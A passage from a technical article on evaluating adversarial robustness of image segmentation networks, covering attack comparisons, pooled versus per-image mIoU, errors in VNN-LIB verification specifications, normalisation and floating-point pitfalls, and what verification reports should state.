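| PDPGD | 11.2% | 32.3% |
| ALMA prox | 1.4% | 30.9% |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| SEA-JSD | 0.7% | 17.2% |
| Worst of all ten | 0.02% | 15.9% |

Every row gives a valid upper bound on the same quantity. Someone who ran only the first attack would conclude that the DDC-AT network is very hard to attack, when it has almost no robustness at this limit. The first attack also had no effect on the second network, but later attacks reduced that network to half its clean score.

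The accuracy of every network with half-and-half training fell to about 0.5 percent or less. Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 17.0 percent for such a network on Pascal VOC, using 100 steps of their own attack. Their network was not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained one with the same method, and the ten attacks reduced its mIoU to 0.02 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the new network also had a lower clean score, 51.6 percent compared with 74.5 percent for the original.

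Training only on attacked images preserved more accuracy under attack but worsened results on clean images. The best DeepLabV3 network trained this way on Cityscapes kept 68.8 percent accuracy under attack, while its clean mIoU (pooled over the dataset) was 33.3 percent, half that of an ordinary network.

Croce and colleagues reached similar conclusions with SEA, an ensemble of three attacks, two aimed at accuracy and one at mIoU. They trained their own robust networks with PIR-AT, which starts adversarial training from an already robust image classifier. On Pascal VOC, with a limit of 12 grey levels, one of these networks had an accuracy of 56.6 percent under the earlier attack CosPGD, 45.3 percent under SegPGD and 28.1 percent under SEA. With a limit of 4 levels, its accuracy was between 88.6 and 89.0 percent under all three. Agreement between attacks at a small limit therefore doesn't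 show that any of them is strong enough at a larger one.

They also compared attacks using Rony and colleagues' definition of success. On 77 percent of the 160 Pascal VOC images tested, ALMA prox failed to make a robust network misclassify 99 percent of the pixels within 32 grey levels, so the network seemed to withstand the attack. Another attack succeeded on every image in fewer steps.

Attacks designed for another network can be weaker still. On ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes of objects and scenery, Croce and colleagues altered images to fool an ordinary network and then tested a robust one on them. With changes limited to 8 grey levels, the robust network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.6 percent. SEA, which attacked the robust network directly, reduced it to 33.3 percent.

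### Current figures

Matyasko and colleagues compared six single attacks, each run for 300 steps, in 21 settings. Their new attack focuses first on pixels that the network labels correctly with high confidence, then shifts towards less certain ones. It gave the lowest accuracy in 16 settings and the lowest mIoU in 13, counting ties, so no attack was best in every setting.

The next table sets their results for PIR-AT networks beside those of SEA. Each cell gives accuracy and then mIoU, in percent.

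| Network and dataset | Limit (grey levels) | Clean | Attack on the plain loss | Lowest of six single attacks | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 4 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 89.0 / 65.5 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 8 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 77.2 / 45.8 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 12 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 53.1 / 23.2 | 30.7 / 9.7 | 28.1 / 5.5 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 8 | 70.5 / 31.8 | 35.2 / 8.9 | 27.5 / 7.0 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
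| Segmenter, ADE20K | 8 | 69.1 / 28.6 | 39.8 / 9.4 | 34.0 / 7.5 | 33.3 / 5.4 |

The older ensemble still gives the lower figure in almost every cell, particularly for mIoU, because it includes an attack designed for that score and keeps the most damaging result for each image. DDC-AT networks fail at far smaller limits. At a limit of one grey level, the strongest of the six attacks reduced one network's accuracy on Cityscapes from 94.9 to 2.7 percent, while the attack on the plain loss reduced it to 16.2 percent.

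These networks have no certificates, so the lower end of each bracket is zero. The upper end may fall again if stronger attacks are found. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more effective attack in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*. It starts from sensitive pixels, chosen by the network's confidence, and spreads to more confident ones. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA, which relies on gradients, can overestimate the robustness of a network whose gradients don't help an attacker.

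Large benchmarks use lighter attacks to save computation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models and runs three attacks for 20 steps each. With a limit of 8 grey levels, almost all the models failed completely. A stronger attack would not change that finding, since it could only lower the scores. For a model that does well, the lowest of the three scores is only an upper bound on its worst-case performance, although the benchmark presents it as the worst case itself. Croce and colleagues found that SEA's results still dropped substantially between 50 and 300 steps.

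### Worst accuracy and worst pooled mIoU

Keeping the most damaging attack for each image gives the lowest average accuracy that a set of attacks can reach. It doesn't necessarily give the lowest mIoU pooled over a dataset, because each class's IoU is a single fraction computed from the pixels of all images.

Suppose a model labels every pixel correctly in two 100-pixel images before any attack. The first image has 96 pixels of road and 4 of pedestrian, and the second has 84 of road and 16 of pedestrian. Two attacks are available for each image. "Add" makes the model label some road pixels as pedestrian, 12 in the first image and 18 in the second. "Erase" makes it label all the pedestrian pixels as road.

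| First image | Second image | Accuracy | IoU, road | IoU, pedestrian | Pooled mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Add | 0.85 | 150/180 = 0.83 | 20/50 = 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Erase | Add | 0.89 | 162/184 = 0.88 | 16/38 = 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Add | Erase | 0.86 | 168/196 = 0.86 | 4/32 = 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Erase | Erase | 0.90 | 180/200 = 0.90 | 0/20 = 0.00 | 0.45 |

"Add" makes more pixels wrong than "erase" in each image, so choosing the attacks that minimize accuracy gives the first row. The last row has the lowest mIoU, even though its accuracy is the highest of the four. The better attack on the first image also depends on the attack on the second. "Add" on the first image gives the lower mIoU if the second also gets "add" (0.62 against 0.65), but "erase" gives the lower mIoU if the second gets "erase" (0.45 against 0.49).

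Choosing one of three attacks for each of the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC gives $3^{1449}$ combinations, too many to try. Croce and colleagues therefore start with the single best attack on every image, then go through the images in random order and switch an image's attack whenever this lowers the pooled mIoU. They stop when no switch helps, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. The result is a valid upper bound on the worst-case mIoU, though another combination of the same attacked images might score lower.

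Certificates have the same problem. If only the smaller pedestrian in the earlier pooling example (100 pixels against 9,900) is certain to stay correctly segmented, the average certified IoU is 0.5, but the pooled IoU can fall to 0.01. A valid pooled certificate must divide the number of class pixels certain to stay correct by the class's total pixels plus the largest possible number of false positives in each image, with all counts summed over the images.

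The choice between pooling and averaging can also hide what an attack does. Halmosi and colleagues tested the smaller of two PIR-AT networks on Pascal VOC:

| Score | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU pooled over the dataset | 72.1% | 32.8% |
| mIoU averaged over images | 74.1% | 13.2% |

The two scores nearly agree on clean images but differ by a factor of 2.5 under attack. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to be robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In one of their examples, the attacks remove small birds completely from the predicted segmentation but leave much of a large bird.

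### Certificate and attack on 500 pet images

Massena and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the robust pixel accuracy of one Lipschitz-constrained network, using 500 images of 128 by 128 pixels from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. The lower bound is the certified pixel accuracy, computed at a range of 2-norm budgets. For the upper bound, they ran three attacks, ALMA, ASMA and PDPGD, and kept the lowest accuracy for each image. Both bounds use the annotation as the reference and pixel accuracy as the score, so taking the lowest accuracy for each image is correct here.

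The attacked accuracy stayed above the certified accuracy, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Massena and colleagues give three reasons. First, their bounds are tight only at small budgets, and robustness at larger ones would require a network trained to be more robust and less accurate. Second, as the budget grows, the certificate covers more logit changes that no real image produces. Third, the attacks may miss the worst image.

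The first two reasons would mean that the network is more robust than its certificate guarantees, and the third that it is less robust than the attacks suggest. The experiment can't show how much of the gap each one explains. Massena and colleagues describe their networks as very robust in practice, but they base this on three attacks, at least two of which, ALMA and PDPGD, were designed to find the smallest successful change, not the lowest accuracy within a budget. Attacks designed to minimize accuracy within a 2-norm budget would be a better test. If they lowered the upper curve, weakness in the original attacks would explain part of the gap. Otherwise, a loose certificate would become the more likely explanation, though only a tighter bound could confirm it.

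## Checking that the encoded property is the intended one

A verifier works from a file that encodes the property, so a mistake in that file can turn a correct computation into a false claim about the network. To write the file, the engineer translates the property from a sentence into a formula, then translates the formula into numerical limits. Either step can change the meaning without causing an error message.

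### What the file contains

In the verification competition, a problem consists of a network file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and a specification file in VNN-LIB. The VNN-LIB file declares a variable for every input and output of the network and then lists conditions on those variables.

Suppose a network reads two pixels, (0.6, 0.5), and returns logits for road, pedestrian and pavement. Road should keep the highest logit when each pixel changes by up to 0.04. The file could look like this, with comments after the semicolons:

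```
(declare-const X_0 Real)      ; first pixel
(declare-const X_1 Real)      ; second pixel
(declare-const Y_0 Real)      ; road
(declare-const Y_1 Real)      ; pedestrian
(declare-const Y_2 Real)      ; pavement
(assert (>= X_0 0.56))
(assert (<= X_0 0.64))
(assert (>= X_1 0.46))
(assert (<= X_1 0.54))
(assert (or (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))
            (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))))
```

The four conditions on the pixels define the input set. The last condition is the violation, in which another class scores at least as high as road. The verifier searches for values that meet all the conditions at once, so "unsat" means the property holds.

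Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the engineer has to negate the intended property by hand. Negation swaps "and" and "or". For example, if the property is that road must score higher than pedestrian *and* pavement, the violation is that pedestrian *or* pavement scores at least as high as road.

If the engineer writes down the desired output instead of the violation, the unaltered image meets every condition, and the verifier returns it as a "counterexample" to a good network. A network that labels every allowed image as pedestrian gets "unsat", which looks like a proof. Writing "and" in place of "or" is harder to notice. The violation then requires both rival classes to score at least as high as road at the same time, so a network on which only pedestrian outscores road would pass.

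For a whole mask, the "or" has to cover every pixel as well as every rival class. The 128 by 128 image with 11 classes needs 163,840 alternatives. If the engineer joined the pixels with "and", the file would describe an image on which every pixel is wrong, and a proof would guarantee only that at least one pixel keeps its label.

The specification must also account for ties. Bollig assigns a tied input to the class with the smallest index. Road comes first in the file above, so it would win a tie, and `>=` makes the property slightly stricter than necessary. If pedestrian came first, the pixel would be labeled pedestrian in a tie, and a file with `>` would not count this as a violation. Using `>=` is safe with either class order.

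These files are also too long to proofread. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness specification that is one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, for a network with only 792 inputs. Written the same way, a specification for a 2048 by 1024 colour image would need about 19 million lines for the inputs alone.

The original VNN-LIB format had no well-defined syntax, so every tool had its own parser, and the parsers differed in small ways. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and types. It can also express nonlinear conditions and properties of several networks. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the competition's regular track came with a 2.0 version. The grammar and types make a file's meaning clearer, but someone still has to check that the file says what was intended.

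### Auditing a published file

Pal and colleagues print a complete specification for their 4 by 4 example, which is short enough to check line by line. In that example, lowering two pixels from 254 to 253 changes the label of two of the thirteen background pixels to 7, which gives an RV of 0.875 and a sensitivity of 1.

#### The input lines

The file declares sixteen inputs. Fourteen have equal lower and upper limits, and inputs 4 and 13 range from 253 to 254. These are the only two pixels with a brightness of 254, so the limits match the description.

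The paper lists the pixels column by column. Inputs 8, 9 and 10, with values 2, 0 and 1, are nearly black pixels that form the digit's vertical stroke, so the order is consistent. But a network that reads images row by row would receive the digit lying on its side. Turning the numbers in the file back into a picture quickly reveals this error.

The two variable pixels can take any real value in their range, including 253.5. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so only four images in the input set could be stored in one. Running the network on those four images would answer the question for them without a verifier.

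The paper gives two formulas for the attack, one with a separate strength for each pixel and one with a single strength for all pixels. The file uses separate strengths, so it also covers an image in which only one of the two pixels gets darker. A proof of the file's property would hold for both formulas, but a counterexample might not be possible with a single strength.

#### The output lines

The file declares sixteen outputs and sets each equal to its intended label, 10 for background and 1 for the digit. These constraints describe the desired mask instead of the violation, so under the competition's convention a perfect network would receive "sat" and a network that never produces the right mask would receive "unsat".

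#### The score lines

The remaining lines limit RV to between 0.9 and 1, sensitivity to at most 0.8, and robust IoU to between 0.8 and 1. The file never declares these three names, so a strict parser would reject it. Declaring them would not be enough, because no line connects them to the sixteen outputs. The verifier could set RV to 0.95 for any mask, so the condition on RV would have no effect.

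The units also conflict. The paper defines RV as a percentage, so a fully robust mask has an RV of 100, which exceeds the upper limit of 1. The example uses fractions, so the limits are probably fractions too.

For sensitivity, the text gives a limit of 100 and the file gives 0.8. The example's value of 1 passes under the text and fails under the file. With sixteen pixels in the mask and two under attack, sensitivity can never exceed 16/2 = 8, so a limit of 100 could not fail for any network. The limit of 0.8 makes more sense, because it follows exactly from the limit on RV:

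$$\text{RS} = \frac{16}{2}\,(1 - \text{RV}) \le 8 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.8$$

The sensitivity line therefore adds nothing to the RV line.

The limit on RV conflicts with the output lines. An RV of at least 0.9 would permit one changed pixel, since 15/16 is about 0.94, but the output lines fix all sixteen labels. The limit on robust IoU is stricter than the one on RV. If we average over the classes in either mask, as the example does, a single changed pixel passes in only one of these cases:

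| Changed pixel | Robust IoU | At least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| Background becomes 1 | (12/13 + 3/4) / 2 = 0.837 | Yes |
| 1 becomes background | (13/14 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.798 | No |
| Background becomes 7 | (12/13 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.641 | No |

The inequalities in the text contain another mistake. The one for RV is

$$\text{RV}_{\min} \le \text{RV}_{\text{org}} \le \text{RV}_{\max}$$

where $\text{RV}_{\text{org}}$ is the value for the *unperturbed* image. That value is always 1, so every network meets the condition, however fragile it is. The corresponding inequality for sensitivity has no meaning, because sensitivity is undefined without an attack. Pal and colleagues must have meant the scores under attack. Their experimental results don't depend on the file, because they computed the scores directly from reachable sets.

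#### What a corrected file would state

Computing RV takes a separate proof for each pixel, so RV cannot be a variable in a single file. An engineer who wants an RV of at least 0.9 can write sixteen files, each describing a violation at one pixel, and require at least fifteen to return "unsat".

The alternative is to add layers to the network that count how many pixels match the reference mask. The network then has one output, and the input lines stay as they are. A single line replaces all the output and score lines:

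```
(assert (<= Y_0 14))
```

"Unsat" now means that every allowed image keeps at least fifteen labels. This is a guarantee about the worst single image, so it is weaker than an RV of 0.9. The counting layers also work for the IoU of one class. An IoU of at least 0.8 means that the intersection of the two masks has at least 0.8 times as many pixels as their union, which is a linear condition on the two counts.

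### How the competition worded a segmentation property

The verification competition used the counting approach in its Carvana U-Net benchmark. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe two simplified networks that segment 31-by-47-pixel photographs of cars. Engineers at the car maker Chongqing Changan proposed them. Each network takes three colour channels and a fourth channel holding a reference mask, and outputs only the number of pixels that match this mask.

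The property requires at least 1,315 pixels to be "correctly predicted" whenever each colour value changes by at most 1 or 3 grey levels. The description gives this as 90 percent of the pixels. The image has 1,457 pixels, so up to 142 may be counted as incorrect, enough to fill a block of 11 by 12 pixels.

The word "correctly" is misleading because the reference is a "model-produced mask", not an annotation. The description doesn't specify which model produced the mask. If it was the network being verified, the property is about the stability of that network's output.

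The mask channel is a possible source of error because it is an input, so the file must give limits for it. If those limits let the mask change along with the colours, the attack would also change the reference. The benchmark table lists about 4,300 variable inputs, which is close to the 4,371 values in the three colour channels and well below the 5,828 in all four, so the mask channel appears to be fixed.

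The choice of images also affects what the results mean. The engineers drew the test cases from images on which the networks did very well. For one network, these were 52 of 318 images, so the proofs are no evidence about the other 266. The network got 98.8 percent of the pixels right on those 52. If that figure measures agreement with the annotation and the proof's reference is the network's own clean prediction, a proof guarantees an accuracy of about 89 percent on such an image.

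The U-Net was not among the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition, so there is no current competition result for this property. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a segmentation task. The closest is a small version of the object detector YOLO, whose property is that at least one box still finds the object. That property is violated when every box misses the object, so the file needs "and" where a mask property needs "or".

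### The embedding gap

People state a property about camera images, but the verifier checks it on the numbers that enter the network. Before an image reaches the network, software usually resizes it, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the camera images and the network's inputs the *embedding gap*.

Let $e$ be the conversion from images to network inputs, $f$ the network, and $u$ the conversion from its outputs back to a mask. The full perception function is $u \circ f \circ e$, meaning $e$ first, then $f$, then $u$. If $s$ is the system that uses it, such as an automatic brake, a complete argument has three parts:

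$$\Xi(f), \qquad \forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$$

The verifier proves only $\Xi(f)$, a property of the network. Someone then has to show that $\Xi(f)$ implies $\Phi$, the intended property on real images, and that $\Phi$ implies $\Psi$, the requirement on the whole system. Errors of scale make the first implication fail.

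#### Eight grey levels that become two

Suppose the software divides each pixel by 255, subtracts 0.5 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.25. A pixel with grey level 153 becomes 0.6 and then 0.4. The specification should allow changes of 8 grey levels. On a scale from 0 to 1 this is 8/255, or 0.031, and after the division by 0.25 it is 0.125. An engineer who forgets this division and applies 0.031 to the network's inputs gets a much smaller input set:

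| Limit applied to the network input | Range of the input | Range in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (correct) | 0.27 to 0.53 | 145 to 161 |
| 0.031 (mistaken) | 0.37 to 0.43 | 151 to 155 |

The report would claim robustness to 8 grey levels when the proof covers only 2. A limit that is too small is more likely to go unnoticed than one that is too large, because it produces the proof people wanted, while a limit that is too large tends to produce counterexamples that someone will investigate.

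Limits on valid pixel values can go wrong in the same way. After the conversion, black is −2 and white is 2. If the engineer keeps the usual limits of 0 and 1, a dark pixel with grey level 77 has an allowed range of about −0.92 to −0.67, which lies entirely outside those limits. The input set is then empty, and the verifier can return "unsat" for any network.

Resizing can also change the limit. If the software shrinks the camera image by averaging blocks of four pixels, changes of up to 8 levels per pixel stay within 8 levels in the small image. Bicubic resizing can enlarge the change because it gives some pixels negative weights. Midway between pixels, one common version uses weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. If the outer pixels change in the opposite direction to the inner ones, the resized pixel changes by 1.25 times as much, or up to 1.56 times in two dimensions.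 A change of 8 levels in the camera image can then become 12.5 levels, which a limit of 8 on the small image does not cover.

#### Keeping the conversion in the specification

Vehicle is a specification language that lets the engineer write the conversion as part of the property. For the example above, a specification might contain:

```
normalise : Image -> Image
normalise x = foreach i j . (x ! i ! j - 0.5) / 0.25

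stable : Label -> Image -> Bool
stable label image = forall change .
  small change and valid (image + change) =>
    labelled label (normalise (image + change))
```

Here `small` limits each change to 8/255, and `valid` keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Both apply to the image before normalisation, where these numbers have their usual meaning. The engineer writes the desired property with "forall", and Vehicle's compiler works out the limits on the network's inputs and negates the property. The compiler can also pass the property to Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, where someone can reason about the rest of the system.

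Vehicle is the only tool Cordeiro and colleagues compare that addresses the embedding gap. It connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, another specification language. It also can't check whether `normalise` matches the car's software, so the engineer still has to compare the two on real images.

A simpler remedy is to put the subtraction and division into the ONNX file as the network's first layer. The limits in the VNN-LIB file then refer to ordinary pixel values, and any verifier that handles linear layers can use the ONNX file.

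### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers treat networks as functions on real numbers, but computers run networks with floating-point numbers, whose limited precision causes a small rounding error at almost every step. As a result, a property that holds for the real-valued network can fail for the program.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate this with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in their layers:

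$$\text{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x| + 1}$$

Over the real numbers, a larger $x$ always gives a larger result. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller result, 0.93749994.

The order of operations also matters, because $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b + c)$ can round differently. An ONNX file doesn't fix this order, and a GPU may use a different order from a CPU. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers had proved over the real numbers. Others built networks with hidden backdoors that an analysis over the real numbers misses.

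One could instead verify the program itself with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 short C programs, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdict for every program, for example by construction or by trying all inputs. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 percent of cases, a wrong one in 3 percent, and none in the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh barely helped. The segmentation networks in VeriVITAL's tests had at least 5.5 million parameters, so this approach is not yet feasible for them.

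An engineer can add a safety margin by proving that the logit for road exceeds every other logit by at least 0.01. The proof then also holds for the program if rounding never changes the difference between two logits by that much. Running the network on several machines gives an estimate of the rounding error but can't prove an upper bound on it.

The margin matters more for masks than for single labels, because requiring it leaves more border pixels unproved. Converting a network to 8-bit numbers to make it run faster in a vehicle can change its outputs much more than ordinary rounding does, so the engineer should verify the converted network.

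### Tests for the file and the verifier

Programmers test a program on cases with known answers, and an engineer can do the same with a specification. Each of these changes to a file has a predictable result:

| Change | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Delete the conditions on the outputs | Any allowed image, as a "counterexample" |
| Replace one reference label with a wrong one | Counterexample |
| Shrink the input set to the unaltered image | Verified, if the reference is the clean prediction |
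| Let every pixel range from black to white | Counterexample, unless the network ignores its input |
| Shrink the input set to an image that an attack found | Counterexample |

Deleting the output conditions and running the verifier again shows whether the input set is empty. The verifier then only has to find an image that meets the input conditions, so "unsat" means there is none. Verifiers may not warn about an empty input set. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that when a verifier splits a problem into pieces, it may count a piece with contradictory conditions as verified. This is correct because the piece contains no images that could fail. But if the conditions in the original file contradict each other, the same reasoning "proves" the property for every network.

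Given a wrong reference label, the verifier should always return a counterexample, because the unaltered image already violates the property. If it returns "unsat", the engineer may have written the desired output instead of the violation. To test the whole process from image to property file, the engineer should run the deployed software, including the resizing and normalisation, on an image from an attack, then check that the converted image lies within the limits in the file.

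Cases with known answers also test the verifier. In 2026, the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, with one result counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results and nnenum had 58, although these counts include missing counterexamples. Two of the benchmarks are designed to expose such errors. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks, only half of which have a counterexample. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

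#### Finding where the verdict changes

A verdict at one value of $\epsilon$ doesn't show how close the network is to the limit, so the engineer can repeat the verification with smaller and larger values. If a proof succeeds at 8 grey levels but a counterexample turns up at 4, something is wrong with the files or the verifier.

Müller and colleagues describe an efficient search method that researchers used to choose suitably hard problems for the OVAL21 benchmark. One binary search finds the largest $\epsilon$ at which an attack still fails, and another finds the smallest $\epsilon$ at which a fast verification method no longer succeeds. The true limit lies between these two values.

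The value of $\epsilon$ at which the verdict changes can also show an error of scale. With the earlier network that separates bright images from dark ones, the verdict for the image (0.6, 0.5) should change at $\epsilon = 0.05$ if each pixel may change independently. If it changes at 0.2 instead, the engineer has probably applied the limit after dividing the pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25.

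Thresholds on a score need the same test. For the U-Net property, "more than 1,457 matching pixels" must fail, because the image has only 1,457 pixels. In the file by Pal and colleagues, raising the sensitivity limit from 8 to 100 could never change a verdict, so trying this would have shown that the limit in the text had no effect.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "verdict boundary" in a different sense, for the point at which a verifier has split a problem into pieces small enough to prove. Finding these points faster cut the average running time by 17 to 30 percent, but finding them does not identify the $\epsilon$ or threshold at which a property stops being true.

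### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret a verification result for a segmentation network only if the report includes the following:

1. **Network:** the exact version, its number format, and whether the resizing and normalisation are part of the verified file.
2. **Images:** how many there were, how someone chose them, and the network's clean scores on them.
3. **Input set:** the formula for the altered images, with limits in grey levels, degrees or another physical unit. For geometric changes, this includes the interpolation rule and the treatment of empty borders.
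4. **Evidence that the labels stay the same:** who judged the altered images, and how.
5. **Reference mask:** the annotation or the clean prediction, whether it moves with the image, and which pixels the score excludes.
6. **Score:** its formula and threshold, including the rules for absent classes, averaging over images, ties and abstentions.
7. **What the score counts:** pixels that keep their label under every alteration, or the number that survive on the worst single image.
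8. **Type of guarantee:** worst case or share of random draws, with the confidence level and the distribution of the draws. It should also state whether the proof covers floating-point execution.
9. **Results:** the numbers of proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases, with the verifier's version, settings and time limit.
10. **Tests:** the strongest attack on the same input set, the values at which the verdict changes, and the outcome of the checks with known answers.
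11. **Files:** the ONNX and VNN-LIB files themselves, so that others can repeat the audit.
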